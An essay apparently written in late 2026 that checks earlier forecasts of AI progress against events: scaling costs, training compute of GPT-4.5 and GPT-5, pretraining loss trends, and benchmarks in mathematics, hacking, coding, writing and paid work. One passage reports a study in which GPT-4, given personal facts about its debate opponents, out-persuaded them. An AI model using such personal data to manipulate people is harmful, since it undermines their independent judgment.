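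Erdil cared about transfer because he doubted that models would replace people throughout the economy without it. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies, and models had nothing like that flexibility. They also had odd gaps. GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, for example, even though its training text may well have included the game's complete solution. One such gap does little harm, but Erdil expected many more to appear once companies tried to give AI whole jobs.

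More generally, he distrusted arguments with extraordinary conclusions. He gave a 50% chance that forecasts based on compute had captured most of what mattered. If they had, he would roughly agree with Cotra, whose median for automating remote work was 13 years. If they had missed something, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Weighting the two cases equally would halve Cotra's 50% chance of automation within 13 years to about 25%, plus whatever the pessimistic case added. His median was 40 years, with a one in three chance of more than 75.

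Cotra agreed about transfer and thought it probably would not improve much in the next few years, but she denied that AI research needed it. A model could acquire instincts for coding from direct training on code, just as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon. It might be very bad at most other things and still speed up the work of building its successor. She expected the gaps to cause delays, which is why her forecast was longer than Kokotajlo's.

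Daniel Kokotajlo thought explicit models and debate were a better guide than distrust of wild conclusions. Cotra had said his dates left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. He answered that the law applies to plans, where people imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong, but not to trends. Nobody looks at decades of steady growth in solar power and halves the slope to be safe. The distinction is good, but it only partly answered the objection to his forecast, because his date also came from imagining steps. He said he could easily imagine AGI in 2025 and had doubled the wait to reach 2027.

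In the future Erdil considered typical, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, within five years. Within ten, a single AI lab might earn around $30 billion a year, and the industry would be valuable but would not transform the economy.

| Erdil's scenario in 2023 | Expected wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | About 5 years | Less than 2 years: models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
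| A lab with $30 billion in yearly revenue | About 10 years | As of early 2025, on course for about 3 years |

The revenue estimate comes from an early 2025 review of the dialogue. OpenAI had taken in $4 billion in 2024, and AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. Two more years at that rate would give $36 billion in 2026.

Erdil had therefore forecast progress that was too slow, by a factor of more than two on mathematics and, if the trend held, about three on revenue. He then shortened his median for the automation of remote work from 40 years to 30. He gave uneven progress as his reason for not cutting it by a half or two thirds. Reasoning had improved and revenue had grown faster than he expected, but models' ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act on their own had improved about as fast as he had thought. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, later put Erdil's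 median at 2045, then 20 years away. That was roughly half the estimate that Erdil, the most skeptical of the three forecasters, had held about two years earlier.

Marcus mainly expected models to be very good at some things but not competent at others, and to be hard to use in an ordinary job. His failed forecasts do not settle whether he was right about this, since he never claimed that mathematics or sales would be the obstacle. He also predicted that "AGI" would lose its meaning as systems met some definitions of it and failed others. When OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an "AGI era", Marcus answered that a high score on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI.

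### A million times the compute

Toby Ord objected that progress requires enormous increases in compute. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published in January 2025, he observed that scaling up AI models has been a huge success, yet the scaling laws behind it show "extremely poor returns to scale". On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. By his account, developers have already done this once, another halving would take another factor of a million, and the one after that is "probably" out of reach.

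The million matches the 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to C^−0.050:

2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

That law has no minimum loss above zero, so all of the loss counts as removable. Under the later formulas, halving only the removable part is much cheaper. The table shows the cost of one halving at constant prices, starting from a $5 million training run.

| Scaling law | What is halved | Increase in compute | Cost of the new run |
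|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formula | Total loss | About 1 million times | $5 trillion |
| 2022 formula | Removable loss | About 90 times | $450 million |
| 2024 correction | Removable loss | About 47 times | $240 million |

Ord's figure is therefore probably too pessimistic as a measure of how much models have left to learn. The correction doesn't change his main point, which is that steady gains require exponentially growing budgets. With the 2022 formula, a second halving costs about $40 billion and a third $3.6 trillion, so a million times the compute produces three halvings instead of one.

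Ord made a similar complaint about inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. Companies often plot a model's score against inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right means ten times as much compute. If progress looks like a straight line on such a chart, the same gain in score requires ten times as much compute with every step.

One reply is that Ord's exchange rate applies to a fixed method, but methods improve as well. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 90-fold in four and a half years without any increase in spending.

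Another reply is that error may be the wrong thing to measure. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a LessWrong post, considers whether usefulness has thresholds. If a query costing $100,000 is only slightly better than one costing $100, hardly anyone will pay for it. But if the expensive query solves an open research problem and the cheap one doesn't, the price may be a bargain. The post leaves open which is the case. Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture shows that AI can solve such problems, and an almost correct proof would have been worth far less.

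More thinking does not always cost more. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. It needed fewer moves when it thought more before each one, which made the whole test cheaper.

The rising costs nevertheless fit Ord's argument. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train. Marcus writes in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that developing the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second covers a whole family of models and probably much more than the final training runs. Even so, no company could repeat an increase that large many times.

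### Progress, size and usefulness

None of the five denied that models would improve in some way. Marcus and Chollet came closest, since each said that scaling language models would not produce a certain kind of thinking. Their objections were the easiest to test and have held up worst against the systems of 2026, although scale alone does not account for those systems' abilities.

nost and Ord doubted the size of the gains. nost expected larger models to be little more than steadier versions of smaller ones, which GPT-4 soon made implausible. Ord's argument is more durable because it concerns cost, and it leaves room for large gains as long as someone will pay for them. It weakens the inference from past jumps in a specific way: the money that made GPT-4 possible was easy to find compared with what two more hundredfold steps would require. Others expected a shortage of training text to stop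 progress even sooner.

Erdil also doubted the size of the next gains, but much of his case was about usefulness, and Marcus's argument has shifted toward usefulness too. In 2020 Marcus argued that GPT-3 did not understand the world. By November 2026 he was arguing that unreliable models had brought companies too little return, that profits remained elusive, and that even real improvements might come too slowly to justify the trillions being invested. These business claims could all be true of a model that surpasses every expert at something. For example, a model that can identify the anonymous reviewer of a paper is superhuman in a way that few people specified in advance, even if nobody can make money from it.

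Cotra took the case for rapid progress seriously, but she still thought that the usefulness of AI systems was evidence about their ability. In early 2025, she pointed out to Kokotajlo that if AI assistants had learned to shop and book meetings reliably in 2024, both of them would have counted it in favor of early superintelligence, so the lack of such assistants had to count at least a little against it. Kokotajlo gave that lack almost no weight because he had expected widely useful assistants to appear only a year or two before superintelligence.

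## Did a successor with a hundred times GPT-4's compute arrive?

As of December 2026, no publicly known model has been trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run with a reasonably precise estimate, for xAI's Grok-3, used about 23 times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's version numbers have gone from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, but each whole number no longer means a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, as it once did.

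### The models that did arrive

The table's figures for 2024 and 2025, except the upper one for GPT-4.5, come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The later figures come from *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that relays a statement by Anthropic, and from guesses by Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Times GPT-4's | Quality of the estimate |
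|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 | Rough |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 to 10 | Rough, disputed |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 23 | Fairly precise |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 | Speculative |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | Up to 5 | Anthropic's own statement |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 | Guess |
| Anthropic's postponed run (January 2027) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 75 | Guess |

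Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes post-training, and the company said that many of the models used considerably less. Some of the models under this limit set records when they came out. By this measure, much of the progress of 2026 came from models closer in compute to GPT-4 than to a successor with a hundred times as much.

OpenAI has published no compute figure for the GPT-6 models, so a larger run could exist without outsiders knowing. A run would need more than four times Grok-3's compute to count as a full step. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it's also unclear under this definition whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

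### What a hundredfold step takes

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips for one hundredfold step is:

2 × 10²⁷ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 580,000

The table extends the calculation to a second step. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip (including cooling and networking), a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

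| | One step beyond GPT-4 | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 chips for 100 days | 580,000 | 58 million |
| Power | 0.8 gigawatts | 81 gigawatts |
| Rental cost | $2.8 billion | $280 billion |
| Training text | 82 trillion tokens | 820 trillion tokens |

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling concluded that two steps would probably be feasible by 2030. The resulting model would exceed GPT-4 in training compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs to cut the power requirement to about 6 gigawatts. It estimated that power alone would limit training to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, chips alone to 9 × 10²⁹ and text alone to 2 × 10³⁰. The time that signals take to travel between chips would become a limit only at a still larger scale.

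Chips were the first obstacle. Until 2024, the largest training clusters probably had about 30,000 H100s. By the calculation above, such a cluster could deliver about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or five times GPT-4's compute, so no cluster in 2023 was large enough to train a hundredfold successor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Not all of it goes to training, since companies also need chips to run their models and test new ideas.

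GPT-4's training run drew perhaps 15 to 25 megawatts of power. Developers planned the first single sites of about a gigawatt for 2026, including OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas. A site of that size could power a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, but it falls far short of what a second hundredfold increase would need.

Money has been a weaker constraint so far. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A $2.8 billion run would have taken a large share of either budget and left much less for the experiments that make a big run worthwhile. At the table's prices, a second hundredfold step would cost about 31 times OpenAI's 2025 budget for research compute.

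### The Skeptic's missing text

Patel's Skeptic expected text to run out first. The Skeptic supposed that a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP, and that the available text was five orders of magnitude short of what it would need. The Skeptic worried that people mistake five orders of magnitude for a factor of five, when it is a factor of 100,000. A few tricks that each double the value of the data would hardly reduce such a shortage.

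The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns a model nearly five steps beyond GPT-4, where each step is a hundredfold increase in compute. By the 20-token rule, a model trained with 10³⁵ FLOP would need almost 600 quadrillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many as a model one step beyond GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A model trained by the rule would use all 300 trillion tokens at around 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 1,350 times GPT-4's compute. So there is probably enough text for one step, but a second would need repeated text, text written by models, or other kinds of data.

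Even so, text became a concern earlier than you would expect from this total, because much of it is poor or repetitive. In a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5, OpenAI researchers said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that data was the tighter one for some kinds of text by GPT-4.5. The Skeptic was therefore right that text was becoming a constraint. But a shortage of text did not force OpenAI to stop at a tenfold increase in compute, since a hundredfold run would also have required a cluster that did not yet exist.

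### GPT-4.5, half a step

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a clean test of more pretraining compute. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the same conversation, quotes a speaker who explains that OpenAI raised the version number by one for each 100-fold increase in compute. A half step therefore meant about ten times the compute, and people with early access gave the same figure for GPT-4.5.

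Epoch AI's list gives a lower figure, about three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI seems to have inferred this from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was tried on models whose compute was known. Such an estimate can't be used to judge what the extra compute achieved, because disappointing scores would lower the compute estimate instead of showing that the extra compute had achieved little.

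A tenfold increase in compute should not have produced a dramatic improvement. Under the 2022 scaling law, it leaves 70% of the removable loss, while a hundredfold increase leaves 49%. The table shows OpenAI's published results for the three models. OpenAI's testing methods changed somewhat over the two years, so small differences mean little.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
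| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 35.7% | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 86.4% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | | 38.2% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | | 30.7% | 38.0% |

These are substantial gains, especially in factual knowledge, which a larger model has more room to store. They looked less impressive in February 2025 because OpenAI had already released reasoning models, and even the small o3-mini scored 87% on the same contest mathematics. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers within five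 months.

tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 fell short of what its compute should have bought. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Methods had little time to improve in those months, so differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow fitted the relationship and used it to predict how far a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should be ahead of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or above it.

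This is good evidence that pretraining still worked, though it doesn't completely isolate the effect of compute. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4, so it also benefited from better text and algorithms, which should help it beat a trend based on compute alone.

### Better in ways nobody could point to

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later left, tried GPT-4.5 before its release. He had waited two years for it because it would show how much a bigger pretraining run alone improves a model. He wrote that everything was a little better, but not in ways that are "trivial to point to".

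GPT-4 had given him the same impression. At a hackathon in its early days, he and others had looked for prompts on which it clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed but were hard to find. GPT-4's word choice was a bit more creative, its jokes were slightly funnier, and it knew a little more about rare subjects. He compared the improvement to a rising tide that makes everything about 20% better.

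Karpathy then posted five unlabeled pairs of answers, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5. He had chosen prompts that called for humor and creativity because he didn't expect much improvement in mathematics or code. His followers preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs. Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5's in all five, and suggested that GPT-4's answers seemed fine at first but were formulaic or slightly odd on a closer reading.

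Five prompts picked by one person are weak evidence. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% of everyday queries and 63% of professional ones. That lead is real, but a casual user would not notice it in every conversation.

Some defenders of scaling objected that most users were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which had benefited from later post-training and better methods, instead of with the original GPT-4. On GPQA, GPT-4.5 leads GPT-4o by 18 points and the original by 36. But the larger lead also reflects everything else OpenAI learned in two years. The fair comparison would be with a GPT-4-sized model trained by the methods of 2025. GPT-4o is probably closer to that than the original is, so the smaller lead is the better estimate of what the larger training run contributed.

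Karpathy's impression doesn't support the idea that future models will be better in ways we cannot specify, because that idea concerns improvements nobody can name beforehand. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples surprised people, but once they had seen it, anyone could describe it and test for it. Karpathy had trouble naming GPT-4.5's improvements even while using the model. Calling a model superhuman in unspecified ways explains nothing if an expert can barely find an advantage and his readers vote against it.

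Still, an improvement that is hard to notice in conversation can be large by other measures. Karpathy's account of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 sounds equally underwhelming, yet that step added 85 points on the bar exam. One would also expect a lower average loss to bring small gains everywhere, and these accumulate over a task with many steps but have little chance to in a joke or a short poem. On balance, GPT-4.5 shows that more pretraining improves many things at once, but it hardly supports the prediction that half a step produces an unmistakable new ability.

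### Why GPT-5 was not a GPT-5

By the old convention, GPT-5 should have taken around 10²⁷ FLOP or more to train. When it appeared in August 2025, Epoch AI judged that it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier whole-numbered GPT had used more than the model before it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had probably planned to release GPT-4.5 as GPT-5.

The reason was a bargain elsewhere in the training process. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. From late 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning models made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers:

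| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With the new methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and the company lacked the time and enough suitable training problems. Rivals were gaining on it, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but counting all the experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop.

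Two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models from OpenAI and other companies had still used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, although the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold per year. Those runs often belonged to companies that were behind in other respects, and the resulting models did not clearly beat smaller models from the leading companies.

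Epoch AI also predicted that scaling up post-training would not stay cheap. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% within eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Despite its modest compute, GPT-5 brought an advance comparable to GPT-4's on the tests that Epoch AI examined. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, grew 36-fold (5.2 doublings) from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold (4.6 doublings) from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase took 29 months instead of 34, so the horizon doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

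The benchmark scores are harder to compare, because the tests that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 were nearly exhausted by 2025. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU. Epoch AI therefore chose tests that were popular in each period and on which the earlier model had done badly. Choosing tests this way favors large gains in both periods, so the comparison can show that GPT-5 was a big advance on the problems people cared about in 2025, but not that the two advances were equal. Epoch AI also compared raw percentage points, and equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in ability.

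The prediction that GPT-5 would be about as big an advance as GPT-4 was roughly right, at least by the time horizon. It had seemed to be the same as the prediction that a hundredfold increase in compute would produce that advance, but the second prediction wasn't tested because OpenAI never made the increase.

### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

Many people concluded from GPT-5's low compute that pretraining had stopped improving, which was half true, according to OpenAI's data on the loss of its models before post-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, which came between them, was an exception, with a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. The general decline resumed with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2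 was very large.

Post-training accounts for most of OpenAI's progress in the years when its pretraining compute was flat. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149.

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration in the loss's decline by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, with a break in February 2026. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased internal model. At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and about 0.12 in the nine months after it. A fall of 0.12 means that a model assigns the correct next token about 13% more probability on average, since e^0.12 ≈ 1.13.

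All of these measurements come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the same kind of private test text that the company used to forecast GPT-4's loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the choice of how much code to include in the training text as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, their loss on code could have dropped faster than their loss on text about history or medicine.

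A change in how models divide text into tokens could also distort the curve. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.50, for a total of 50. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 80 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 50, but its average is 0.625. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Without a correction, the figures could understate progress in the flat years and make the later fall look more exceptional. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubted this but acknowledged that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test data.

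If the acceleration is real, compute alone is a poor explanation. Under a power law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times faster, compute would have to grow by at least seven times as many orders of magnitude per year. If compute had been growing fivefold per year, it would now have to grow at least 5⁷-fold, or about 78,000-fold, per year.

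That figure assumes that OpenAI had been scaling up pretraining all along, which it apparently had not. But even without the comparison to the flat years, the fall is too large for compute alone to explain. Under the 2022 law, which describes general text, training with a hundred times GPT-4's compute lowers the loss by only about 0.07. Code follows a different curve, so the comparison is loose, but nothing suggests that OpenAI multiplied its compute more than a hundredfold within nine months. OpenAI has published the losses only by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall compute explains.

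A plausible explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI also had far more computing capacity than its recent pretraining runs had used. gw's default explanation is that the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and then scaled up quickly.

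Over the four years, the loss fell by about 0.19, or a little under 0.05 per year. If the catch-up account is right, the decline should slow toward roughly that average once the backlog is used up. The decline should instead continue at the 2026 rate or accelerate if AI systems are now speeding up the research. The unreleased model fits either account, because one more model within the same year could still belong to the backlog.

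Anthropic has now published a loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and the loss of its models also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the work on the 2020 scaling laws. He and Pachocki released their data mainly for safety reasons, as a possible basis for limits on how fast companies advance. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on its vertical axis. Gwern had described the same gap between loss and ability in 2020, and six more years of measurements had not closed it.

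### A hundredfold by another count

A successor with a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute, which includes gains from better methods, may already exist. About three and a half years passed between the end of GPT-4's pretraining in 2022 and early 2026, roughly as long as between GPT-2's release and the end of GPT-4's pretraining. If better algorithms and text again raised efficiency between 5-fold and 32-fold, a model with five times GPT-4's raw compute would have 25 to 160 times its effective compute. If Nesov's guess about Claude Fable 5 is right, the same efficiency gains would give that model 75 to 480 times GPT-4's effective compute.

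But the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also larger in effective compute, an increase of 640 to 6,400 times by Aschenbrenner's figures. At his rate of half an order of magnitude per year, efficiency would have improved 56-fold since GPT-4, which would put Fable 5 at about 840 times GPT-4's effective compute. That matches only the low end of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the estimate depends on a guess about Fable 5's size. The first model to come close to a hundred times GPT-4's raw compute may be the one Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

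## Where had models passed people by the end of 2026, and did scale take them there?

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they were finding software flaws faster than programmers could fix them. But on most paid freelance projects, even the best model did worse than a human professional. A 2023 forecast listed several of these strengths and included guesses about some of the limits, so it is one way to judge how much anyone could have foreseen.

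### Steinhardt's forecast

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two ways to forecast. A zeroth-order forecast starts from today's best system and adds whatever improvements feel reasonable, which tends to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. A first-order forecast extends the recent rate of improvement, then adjusts for what might slow it down or speed it up. For example, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had risen by more than 30 points in a year, and Steinhardt saw easy improvements still to come, such as fewer arithmetic errors.

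He called his hypothetical system GPT2030 and assumed a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 500 times GPT-4's compute. He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking, mathematics and finding patterns in huge collections of text, and thought it might also be superhuman at protein design. For mathematics, he proposed a test in which GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would try to prove the same five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave the model a 50% chance of proving more of them than the median professor, and proving them faster.

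Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to work about five times as fast as a person, and its owner to have enough computers to run a vast number of copies. He expected the model's main weakness to be autonomy, since it would need correction after doing work that takes a person several days. It would therefore do best at tasks that draw on its strengths, need no slow or costly experiments, and either split into steps it can do reliably or provide automatic feedback. Mathematics meets all these conditions, because it takes only thinking and writing, and "we know when a theorem has been proved".

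### The score, three years early

Much of the forecast Steinhardt published in June 2023 had come true by the end of 2026, with more than three years still to go.

| Ability | Forecast for 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better than most professionals at proving well-posed theorems | Reached and exceeded |
| Hacking | Superhuman | Largely reached |
| Coding | Superhuman | Reached in contests, not in everyday projects |
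| Protein design | Possibly superhuman | Working designs, but no clear comparison with people |
| Working alone | Several days of human work | About 12 hours of software work at a 50% success rate (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |

The strongest evidence is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in the equations. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about as many as 440 full-time workers put in over a year.

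People disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup without any outside force. Terence Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted. So even if the central idea came from people, AI did much of the work.

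In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. djbinder also tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

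Steinhardt expected models to be good at hacking partly because they can search large bodies of code more patiently than people. By mid-November, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded more cautiously that Anthropic's Mythos model showed a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

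Whether models had passed people at coding depends on the kind of work. At the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11. But code for everyday projects has to do more than pass automatic tests, and much of the AI-written code in METR's study passed the tests without being good enough to use.

For proteins, Steinhardt guessed that a model might need training on the kind of data used by AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialized protein system. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models instead designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes lab tests that showed evidence of binding across five targets, with about 11% of the designs binding. No human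 team worked on the same targets, so nobody can say whether that is superhuman.

Steinhardt was therefore mostly right about the abilities, but models gained them without the training run he had assumed. No publicly known model has come close to 500 times GPT-4's compute, and a run of that size would have been very hard to fit into the data centers of 2026. Much of the improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs.

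### Writing, persuasion and research ideas

No program can reliably grade a short story, so researchers use blind comparisons, in which judges don't know whether a person or a model wrote the work. In the blind comparison for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers with graduate training and three leading chatbots each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers chose between the passages.

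When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values above 1 mean readers preferred the AI. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the ratio rose to 1.87. A model can therefore write better than its usual prose suggests. But the study did not test whether a model can decide what is worth writing, which requires more judgment than imitating an established author for a page.

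Steinhardt had worried that models would learn manipulation from millions of conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts it had no clear lead. The human debaters were ordinary participants, not professional persuaders, so the result shows an advantage only over typical people.

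Research ideas are harder to judge, because a proposal can sound better than it turns out to be. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each spent over 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The model's ideas had looked better as proposals, but after execution their scores fell more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

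Models did better on office work with clear instructions. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to compare a model's work with a colleague's, again without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on about 48% of the tasks. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The tasks came with the necessary files and a full description of what to produce, which real clients often don't provide.

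All four comparisons used models weaker than the best of late 2026, so they cannot show that the best models still lagged behind people in taste or research judgment.

### Easy questions and paid projects

Some weaknesses persisted in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they also had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

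The drop is about what occasional random errors would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five tries in a row right with probability:

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

The second figure is more useful to someone who relies on a model all day. Misperceiving an image caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

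The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests something closer to a job. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each on about 21%.

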